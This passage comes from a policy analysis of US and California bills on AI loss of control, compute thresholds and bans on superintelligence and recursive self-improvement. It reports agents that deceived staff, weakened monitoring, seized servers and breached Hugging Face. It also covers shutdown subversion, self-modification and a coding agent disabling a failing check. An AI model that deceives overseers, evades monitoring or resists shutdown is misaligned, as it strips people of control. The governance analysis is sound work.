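Officials and legislators have begun to address this gap. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing models to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In October, three federal bodies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. According to Lau and colleagues, these include limiting agents' access to tools and networks and keeping monitoring systems out of the agents' reach.

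The results are nearly the opposite for an incident OpenAI reported on 20 October. It said that agents doing internal coding tasks had tried to deceive staff and had taken steps to weaken its monitoring systems. The agents were doing ordinary work, so the Kill Switch Act's exclusion for testing would not apply, and Homeland Security could have issued an order. SB 53 would require a report if the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, which OpenAI would first have to judge.

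### Whether a report should depend on injury

The best argument for California's injury condition is that it is easy to apply. A hospital record can show that somebody was hurt, whereas two engineers may disagree about whether they lost control of an agent for ten minutes. The condition also keeps the state from receiving too many trivial reports.

Injury is a poor measure of how much control people have lost. A warehouse robot that briefly ignores its operator and bruises a worker could meet the injury condition if a frontier model was running it, while an agent that copies itself to a thousand machines without hurting anyone would not. The condition also excludes reports of harmless incidents, which could help prevent the first serious accident. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses because these can reveal the same faults as collisions.

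Reporting is also much less disruptive than shutting a model down, so a lower threshold for it makes sense. The FRONTIER Act is broadly right to require reports even when no harm has occurred, but to allow government intervention only when there is a grave risk. It still needs a definition of loss of control. A simple one would cover any case in which a model acts outside limits its developer set and the developer does not stop it at once, including when the model leaves a test environment.

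The usefulness of a reporting deadline also depends on when it starts. In the July breach, OpenAI found on 5 July that agents had taken over software on an internal server. If that discovery had started the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline, a report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. If the 72 hours had started only when staff traced the attack to their own agents on 19 July, the report would have come after the damage. The bill refers to "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief", which favours the earlier date, because a company could not delay the deadline just by failing to draw the obvious conclusion.

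### Frontier models below 10^26

These incident rules apply only to models the law covers. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. He also wrote that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

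SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both define a frontier model by the compute used to train it. If Anthropic has trained at least one model with more than 10^26 operations, it is a frontier developer, but its duties cover only models above that threshold. Anthropic could lose control of a more capable Claude model trained with less compute, and this would not be a critical safety incident under either text, because both describe incidents involving a "frontier model".

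Which operations a law counts could determine whether it covers some models. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. If a developer used 7 × 10^25 operations for the first run and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26, and the law would cover the model. Kaplan's figures would overstate the gap if they left out any of this later training.

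The EU's count is wider because the AI Act's recitals also include computing used to generate synthetic training data, which can be substantial when a large model produces the data for a smaller one. The American texts do not clearly include the larger model's computing. The FRONTIER Act does address such training elsewhere, since an emergency order against one model would normally extend to later models trained largely on its outputs.

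The revenue and spending tests do not close the gap. Under SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, they apply only to companies that already count as frontier developers, and they determine how many duties those companies have. They do not extend either law to models trained with less than 10^26 operations. A company could spend $20 billion on AI, lead the world in capability and still have no duties under the FRONTIER Act if it never started training a model above that threshold.

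The Kill Switch Act might cover more of these models because its threshold is based on the cost of computing. Suppose a rented chip performs 1.5 × 10^18 useful operations an hour and costs $2.50 an hour. Then $100 million buys 40 million hours, or 6 × 10^25 operations, so the bill would cover some models that used well under 10^26 operations. If the price of computing halved, the same money would buy 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and the bill would cover fewer models. Homeland Security would have to update the definition every year, which could correct for this.

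The EU is in a better position for now because its threshold is ten times lower and the Commission can designate models below it. But any fixed threshold will become less effective as algorithms improve. In the example in Anthropic's policy, algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year. At that rate, after about 25 months (log 10 / log 3 = 2.1 years), developers could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using less than 10^25.

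The FRONTIER Act could make the problem worse. It tells officials to set the threshold so that it covers the models that present catastrophic risk, taking better algorithms into account. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but the Act allows officials only to raise it.

The federal law also limits state rules for more developers than it covers. It protects anyone who builds an AI model, whatever the model's size, from new state duties on catastrophic risk. The developer of a capable model below 10^26 could therefore have no federal duties, and states could not impose their own. Congress could fix this by limiting the override to models that the federal law covers.

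Kaplan's statement also weakens one of the main arguments for using compute, that outsiders can verify it. If public estimates of Claude's training compute were typically too high, an authority cannot rely on them and needs the developer's records. Compute would still be easier to check than controllability, but only if the company cooperates or the authority has the legal power to inspect.

Defenders of compute thresholds can argue that these were only meant to pick out models for a closer look. This defence works if the thresholds catch some harmless models, because a closer look will clear them, but not if the thresholds miss frontier models, because nobody is then required to look.

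A better filter would start with the company. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a developer's total spending reflects its use of compute even when no single model uses much. The FRONTIER Act already measures spending on AI development over three years. Congress could make $1 billion of spending enough on its own for the law to cover a developer, and then apply the duties to that developer's most capable general-purpose models. This would miss a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply, so the law would also need a power like the Commission's to designate individual models.

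## Bills that ban systems because people could not control them

Two bills in the U.S. Congress use loss of control to help define the AI they regulate, instead of listing it among the risks a developer must manage. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), on 29 September 2025. It would require government testing of the largest models and a study of whether any could become a superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, S. 5493, a year later. It would make it a crime to build superintelligence or a system with any one of several abilities that could lead to it.

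### The Hawley and Blumenthal bill

Under S. 2938, AI is superintelligent only if it has all three of the following characteristics, or if somebody could easily modify it to have them:

- It can operate autonomously and effectively for long periods, in open-ended environments and with broad objectives.
- It can match or exceed human performance across most domains or tasks.
- It can potentially change its own functions in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight", with grave risks to humanity.

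The second characteristic is very close to the definition of AGI in Senator Rounds's bill, S. 2604. A system that meets that definition therefore meets only one of Hawley and Blumenthal's three conditions for superintelligence. The third characteristic concerns control, and it resembles the "defeatable control" reading because it is about what the AI could do. A highly intelligent system that could not change itself would not count as superintelligence.

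But the testing duty depends on training compute rather than on the definition. It covers developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, who would have to take part in an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model parameters on request. A developer that refused could not release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The threshold applies whether or not a system has the three characteristics, so a system that had all three but used 9 × 10^25 operations would not be covered. The Secretary of Energy could propose a better test than compute, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it.

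The definition of superintelligence affects only what the programme studies, so a developer could still sell a model even if officials found that it met the definition. Officials would help Congress determine whether AI systems that people control today could become superintelligent or escape oversight. If superintelligence seemed likely, they would also draw up options for preventing or managing it, including nationalisation. The Secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

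MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance blog, supports the bill as a foundation for stronger measures. The institute wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. The post's main criticism is that developers would not have to disclose anything before they train a model or use it internally. The bill is slightly stronger than this criticism implies, because it also covers developers that take steps to start a training run. The Secretary could ask them for information, though they would not have to volunteer it. The restriction on release also applies only when people outside the company get access, so a developer could use a system for its own research without breaching it.

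LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists two cosponsors, one from each party, and no action since the Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee. A broader proposal, summarised by the Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn, includes a programme with the same name and purpose as the one in S. 2938.

### Seven kinds of loss of control

The programme would collect data on how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident", which includes any "loss-of-control scenario". The bill lists seven kinds of scenario, and any one of them counts. Most could cover ordinary errors.

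| What the AI system does | A trivial event that might count |
|---|---|
| Behaves contrary to its instructions or programming | A chatbot told to use 100 words uses 120 |
| Deviates from rules set by its designers or operators | A shop's assistant accepts a return one day late |
| Changes operating rules or safety constraints without authorisation | A coding agent turns off a formatting check that its code keeps failing |
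| Operates beyond its intended scope | A bank's chatbot gives a customer a recipe |
| Pursues goals other than the intended ones | A program in a racing game collects points and never finishes the race |
| Subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms | Perhaps a program that restarts by itself after an operator stops it |
| Otherwise behaves unpredictably "so as to be harmful to humanity" | None |

The bill mentions harm only in describing the last of the seven kinds and does not require it for the others. A court might still take the word "otherwise" as a sign that Congress meant all seven to involve harm to humanity.

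Such a broad definition would not be unfair to developers, because the bill does not punish anyone when a chatbot writes too much, but the same wording would be much more dangerous in a criminal law. It could also make the data useless. If a model breaks a minor instruction in one out of every 200 tasks, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one "loss of control" in 1,000 tasks is 99.3% (1 − 0.995^1000). Nearly every model would get a similar result, so officials could not distinguish a model that makes minor errors from one that evades shutdown. They could solve this by reporting each kind of failure separately.

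### The Sanders and Casar bill

Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, published on 3 September 2026, gives two definitions of superintelligence, and a system needs to meet only one. The first covers AI that can match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The second covers AI that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government.

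The bill they introduced on 23 September seems to set a higher threshold for the first definition. It covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). A system that equalled people at a third of all cognitive tasks might therefore be a superintelligence under the summary but not under the bill.

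This change matters for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on the day Sanders announced the bill, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If Brockman was right that the model could count as AGI, it would match people across a broad range of tasks, and the version in the summary would ban it. A law like this would give companies a reason to stop claiming that their models are AGI, because a prosecutor could quote remarks like Brockman's.

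Sanders argued for the bill on the grounds of control, asking whether people really want a superintelligence that "could act independently of human control" (reported by Cappelletti, 2026, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Yet the first definition does not mention control. Even if scientists proved that a superintelligence would always obey, building it would still be illegal, because the ban is permanent. The October 2025 statement, by contrast, would end its ban once there was scientific agreement on safety and strong public support.

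One advantage of a definition without a control condition is that it would cover a superintelligence that obeys a tyrant, which a threshold based on loss of control would miss.

The second definition is closer to defeatable control, since it covers a system that could take power even if it has shown no tendency to do so. Evaluators cannot test for this ability directly, because they cannot let a model try to disempower humanity. Officials would have to infer it from smaller abilities.

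Besides the ban, the bill would pause work on AI systems trained with 10^25 operations or more. That threshold is a tenth of the one in the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, so it could cover recent Claude models that fall short of 10^26. Stan reports that the pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

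### Six precursor characteristics

The bill also covers systems that are not yet superintelligent. Del Schlangen examined its text in Reason, a libertarian magazine, in November 2026. The bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. It would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them, and it counts use inside a company as deployment.

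Reason identifies the first two of the following characteristics, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) identifies the next three. The sixth is probably the ability to subvert shutdown commands. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, gives this as an example of the dangerous abilities the bill would prohibit.

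1. Automating or greatly accelerating AI research and development
2. Getting around restrictions to hack into computers
3. Giving "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
4. Deceiving people
5. Modifying its own functions
6. Subverting shutdown commands

Deception, self-modification and resistance to shutdown could all weaken people's control of a system. Automated research could weaken it indirectly by leaving people less time to check each new model. Helping to design weapons is mainly a misuse risk, because a model can help a terrorist do this while following every instruction it receives. Hacking could involve either misuse or loss of control. The list therefore combines a control threshold with the kind of dangerous-capability thresholds that companies already use.

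Some of the characteristics are also very common if officials read them literally. A poker program that bluffs can deceive people, and so can any chatbot that plays the murderer in a detective game. The pause's compute threshold would exclude small programs like these, but the ban on precursors depends on what a system can do, so it could cover them.

### One coding agent under both bills

Suppose a company sells a coding agent that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. The agent can work on a software project for a day without help. It keeps a file of instructions for itself, which it rewrites as it learns about the project. The company's own researchers use it to write most of the code for their next model. The agent is still worse than professionals at many office jobs, and it has always obeyed shutdown commands.

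| Question | Hawley and Blumenthal bill | Sanders and Casar bill |
|---|---|---|
| Is it above the compute threshold? | Yes, so the company must join the testing programme | Yes, so the pause applies |
| Does it work autonomously for long periods? | Probably | Not part of the test |
| Does it reach or exceed human level in most domains? | No | No |
| Could it modify itself? | Yes, but it is unclear whether it could escape control by doing so | Yes, which may be enough for a ban |
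| Can it automate or greatly accelerate AI research? | Not part of the definition | Yes, which is enough for a ban |
| Result | Not a superintelligence; the company may sell it | Illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy |

The agent falls outside the Hawley and Blumenthal definition because that definition requires all three characteristics and the agent does office work poorly. Its weaknesses do not exempt it from the Sanders and Casar bill, because one precursor is enough for the ban to apply. If that bill required all six, the ban would not cover the agent as long as it could not resist shutdown. Requiring all the characteristics rather than any one of them makes a large difference even when the evidence is uncertain. If an official thought each had a 50% chance of being present, independently of the others, a system would have a 12.5% chance of meeting the three-part definition and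 about a 98% chance of having at least one of the six precursors.

If the company stopped its researchers from using the agent and had it write only payroll software for customers, the bill would still ban it, because the agent would still have the capacity to automate AI research. A law that covered only what systems do would allow it. Under the bill, a customer who stored a copy could also be breaking the law, because the ban includes possession.

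Hawley and Blumenthal's definition also relies on "could", since its third characteristic concerns changes that could plausibly circumvent control. The word widens their definition less because a system must also have the other two characteristics. A mistake would also have much milder consequences, since officials who wrongly decided that the agent was a superintelligence under S. 2938 would report it to Congress, whereas a similar mistake under S. 5493 could lead to a prosecution.

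### Acting before the capability exists

The sponsors' main evidence is that AI companies have already failed to contain their agents. Sanders's office cites the Hugging Face breach and similar incidents disclosed by Anthropic and Meta. It also points out that all three companies had promised to halt or delay development if their safeguards fell behind, and argues that none took meaningful steps to keep that promise. A statutory ban would replace promises that companies can revise, as Anthropic did with its pause commitment. Casar said that food trucks are more heavily regulated than AI.

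Some people inside the industry agree. Cappelletti quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who endorsed the bill because superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, expected an "existential catastrophe" on the current path. These endorsements are evidence of sincere concern among people who build AI, though they come from individual employees.

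Supporters of a ban also argue that it has to come early. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, says that a superintelligent system, unlike a nuclear weapon, could improve itself, copy itself and resist being shut down. It concludes that if somebody developed superintelligence tomorrow, people would have no means of controlling it. If that is right, a government that waited for proof of superintelligence before acting would be too late to do anything about it.

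Resistbot's online petition *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* relays the same point about timing from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. He adds that laws often regulate categories whose boundaries only experts can interpret, which is a fair answer to the complaint that nobody can define superintelligence exactly. Medicines law, for instance, relies on experts to judge whether a drug is safe enough, but a company usually gets their decision before it sells the drug. An engineer who faces 20 years in prison also needs a way to find out in advance whether a model counts as superintelligence.

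The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, credited Sanders and Casar with taking the danger of superintelligence seriously but wanted a "more measured approach" than their bill, according to Roll Call.

### Whether the ban would outlaw existing AI

Schlangen's main objection in Reason is that the bill would criminalise AI that companies already use. His best evidence is the sponsors' own September press release, which stated that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on the bill's list of precursors. People can argue about whether the recent acceleration at Anthropic counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill also covers a system that can "automate" research, and it does not qualify that word.

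He also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In criminal law, people are usually reckless if they know of a serious risk and ignore it. Developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, so a researcher who suspected that a new model might speed up AI research could commit a crime by training it.

The sponsors could reply that the bill covers frontier models deliberately, because they want to stop frontier development. But Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he was enthusiastic about medical breakthroughs. The sponsors' summary also has the new agency supervise the *removal* of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that they expect developers to repair many systems and keep using them. Removal might work for a model that resists shutdown, but it would not work for the coding agent, which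 uses the same skill to speed up AI research and to write payroll software.

Schlangen's objection is therefore right about the text, at least for the leading coding agents. It does not defeat the argument for acting early. But that argument only supports drawing a line somewhere before superintelligence, and does not show that every precursor should be illegal. Drug law is a better model. Pseudoephedrine, an ingredient in many cold medicines, is also a precursor of methamphetamine. American law allows its sale but limits how much each customer may buy and requires pharmacies to keep records. Congress could likewise ban superintelligence and require a licence for powerful systems with a precursor characteristic. Licence conditions could be stricter for systems that can resist shutdown, an ability with few legitimate uses, than for systems that can write code.

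The bill is unlikely to pass in its present form, and Cappelletti gives it long odds in a Republican Congress. Like S. 2938, it will lapse in January 2027 if it has not become law. Roll Call reports that in the week the sponsors introduced the bill, President Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence wins.

### A ban on recursive self-improvement

Casar has since turned to a narrower idea, a ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI). He posted "Ban RSI" on X the day after METR published its estimate of faster progress at Anthropic. Reason reports that he then told a podcast that a "skinny bill" on the subject would be a priority in the new Congress and might win Republican support. Asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it.

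Representative Ro Khanna, another Democrat, announced plans for a similar measure in late September. His Human Control Over AI Act would ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until the federal government has put safeguards in place, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026). Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) describes the ban as one part of a comprehensive bill.

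Either bill would need a definition, and existing definitions differ greatly. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes recursive self-improvement as the use of AI to automate AI development. As a legal definition, this would cover a researcher who accepts an AI system's suggestion for the next line of code. The Future of Life Institute's *are we close to an intelligence explosion* describes a scenario in which the process starts when a company has a model that outperforms its top researchers and engineers at improving AI. This would be a more serious event, but when it happened would depend on whom the company employed, and the company would know before anyone else.

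A legislator could also base the threshold on the speed of progress, as Anthropic's policy does, or on who makes the decisions. A law based on who decides would bar a company from letting AI start or redesign a large training run without a person's approval.

| What the law would forbid | Would it affect companies now? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI to automate any AI development | Yes, all the leading ones | Covers routine programming |
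| Using a model that beats the company's best researchers at improving AI | Probably not yet | Takes effect late and is hard to test |
| Using AI to double the pace of progress | Possibly Anthropic | Estimates of the pace are too imprecise |
| Letting AI start or redesign a large training run without a person's approval | Only the companies' records could show | People may approve changes they have not understood |

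The last two could work together. A company can follow a rule about approval, an inspector can check compliance in the logs, and the rule protects the point at which one model shapes the next. But a person who receives ten times as many proposals will probably examine each one less carefully, so a sharp rise in the pace of progress could trigger an inspection of how the approvals work. An imprecise estimate of that pace is good enough to justify an inspection, but it would be a poor basis for a prison sentence.

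This kind of law would also regulate an activity instead of a system. The coding agent could keep writing payroll software, and its developer would break the law only by letting it run the training of its successor unsupervised. This would mostly answer the objection about outlawing existing models. But inspectors would need access to companies' internal work, and neither the Hawley and Blumenthal testing programme nor a rule about public releases would guarantee that access.

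Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers a limit to a ban. According to LawAI, he proposes a deal in which the United States and China would accept a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and could agree to pause development altogether if the risks became too high. A speed limit would let companies keep some of the benefits of automated research. But even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR's estimate for the company was too imprecise to show whether it would have broken a limit of twice the earlier pace. American and Chinese inspectors would need more precise estimates for companies that have strong reasons to hide their progress.
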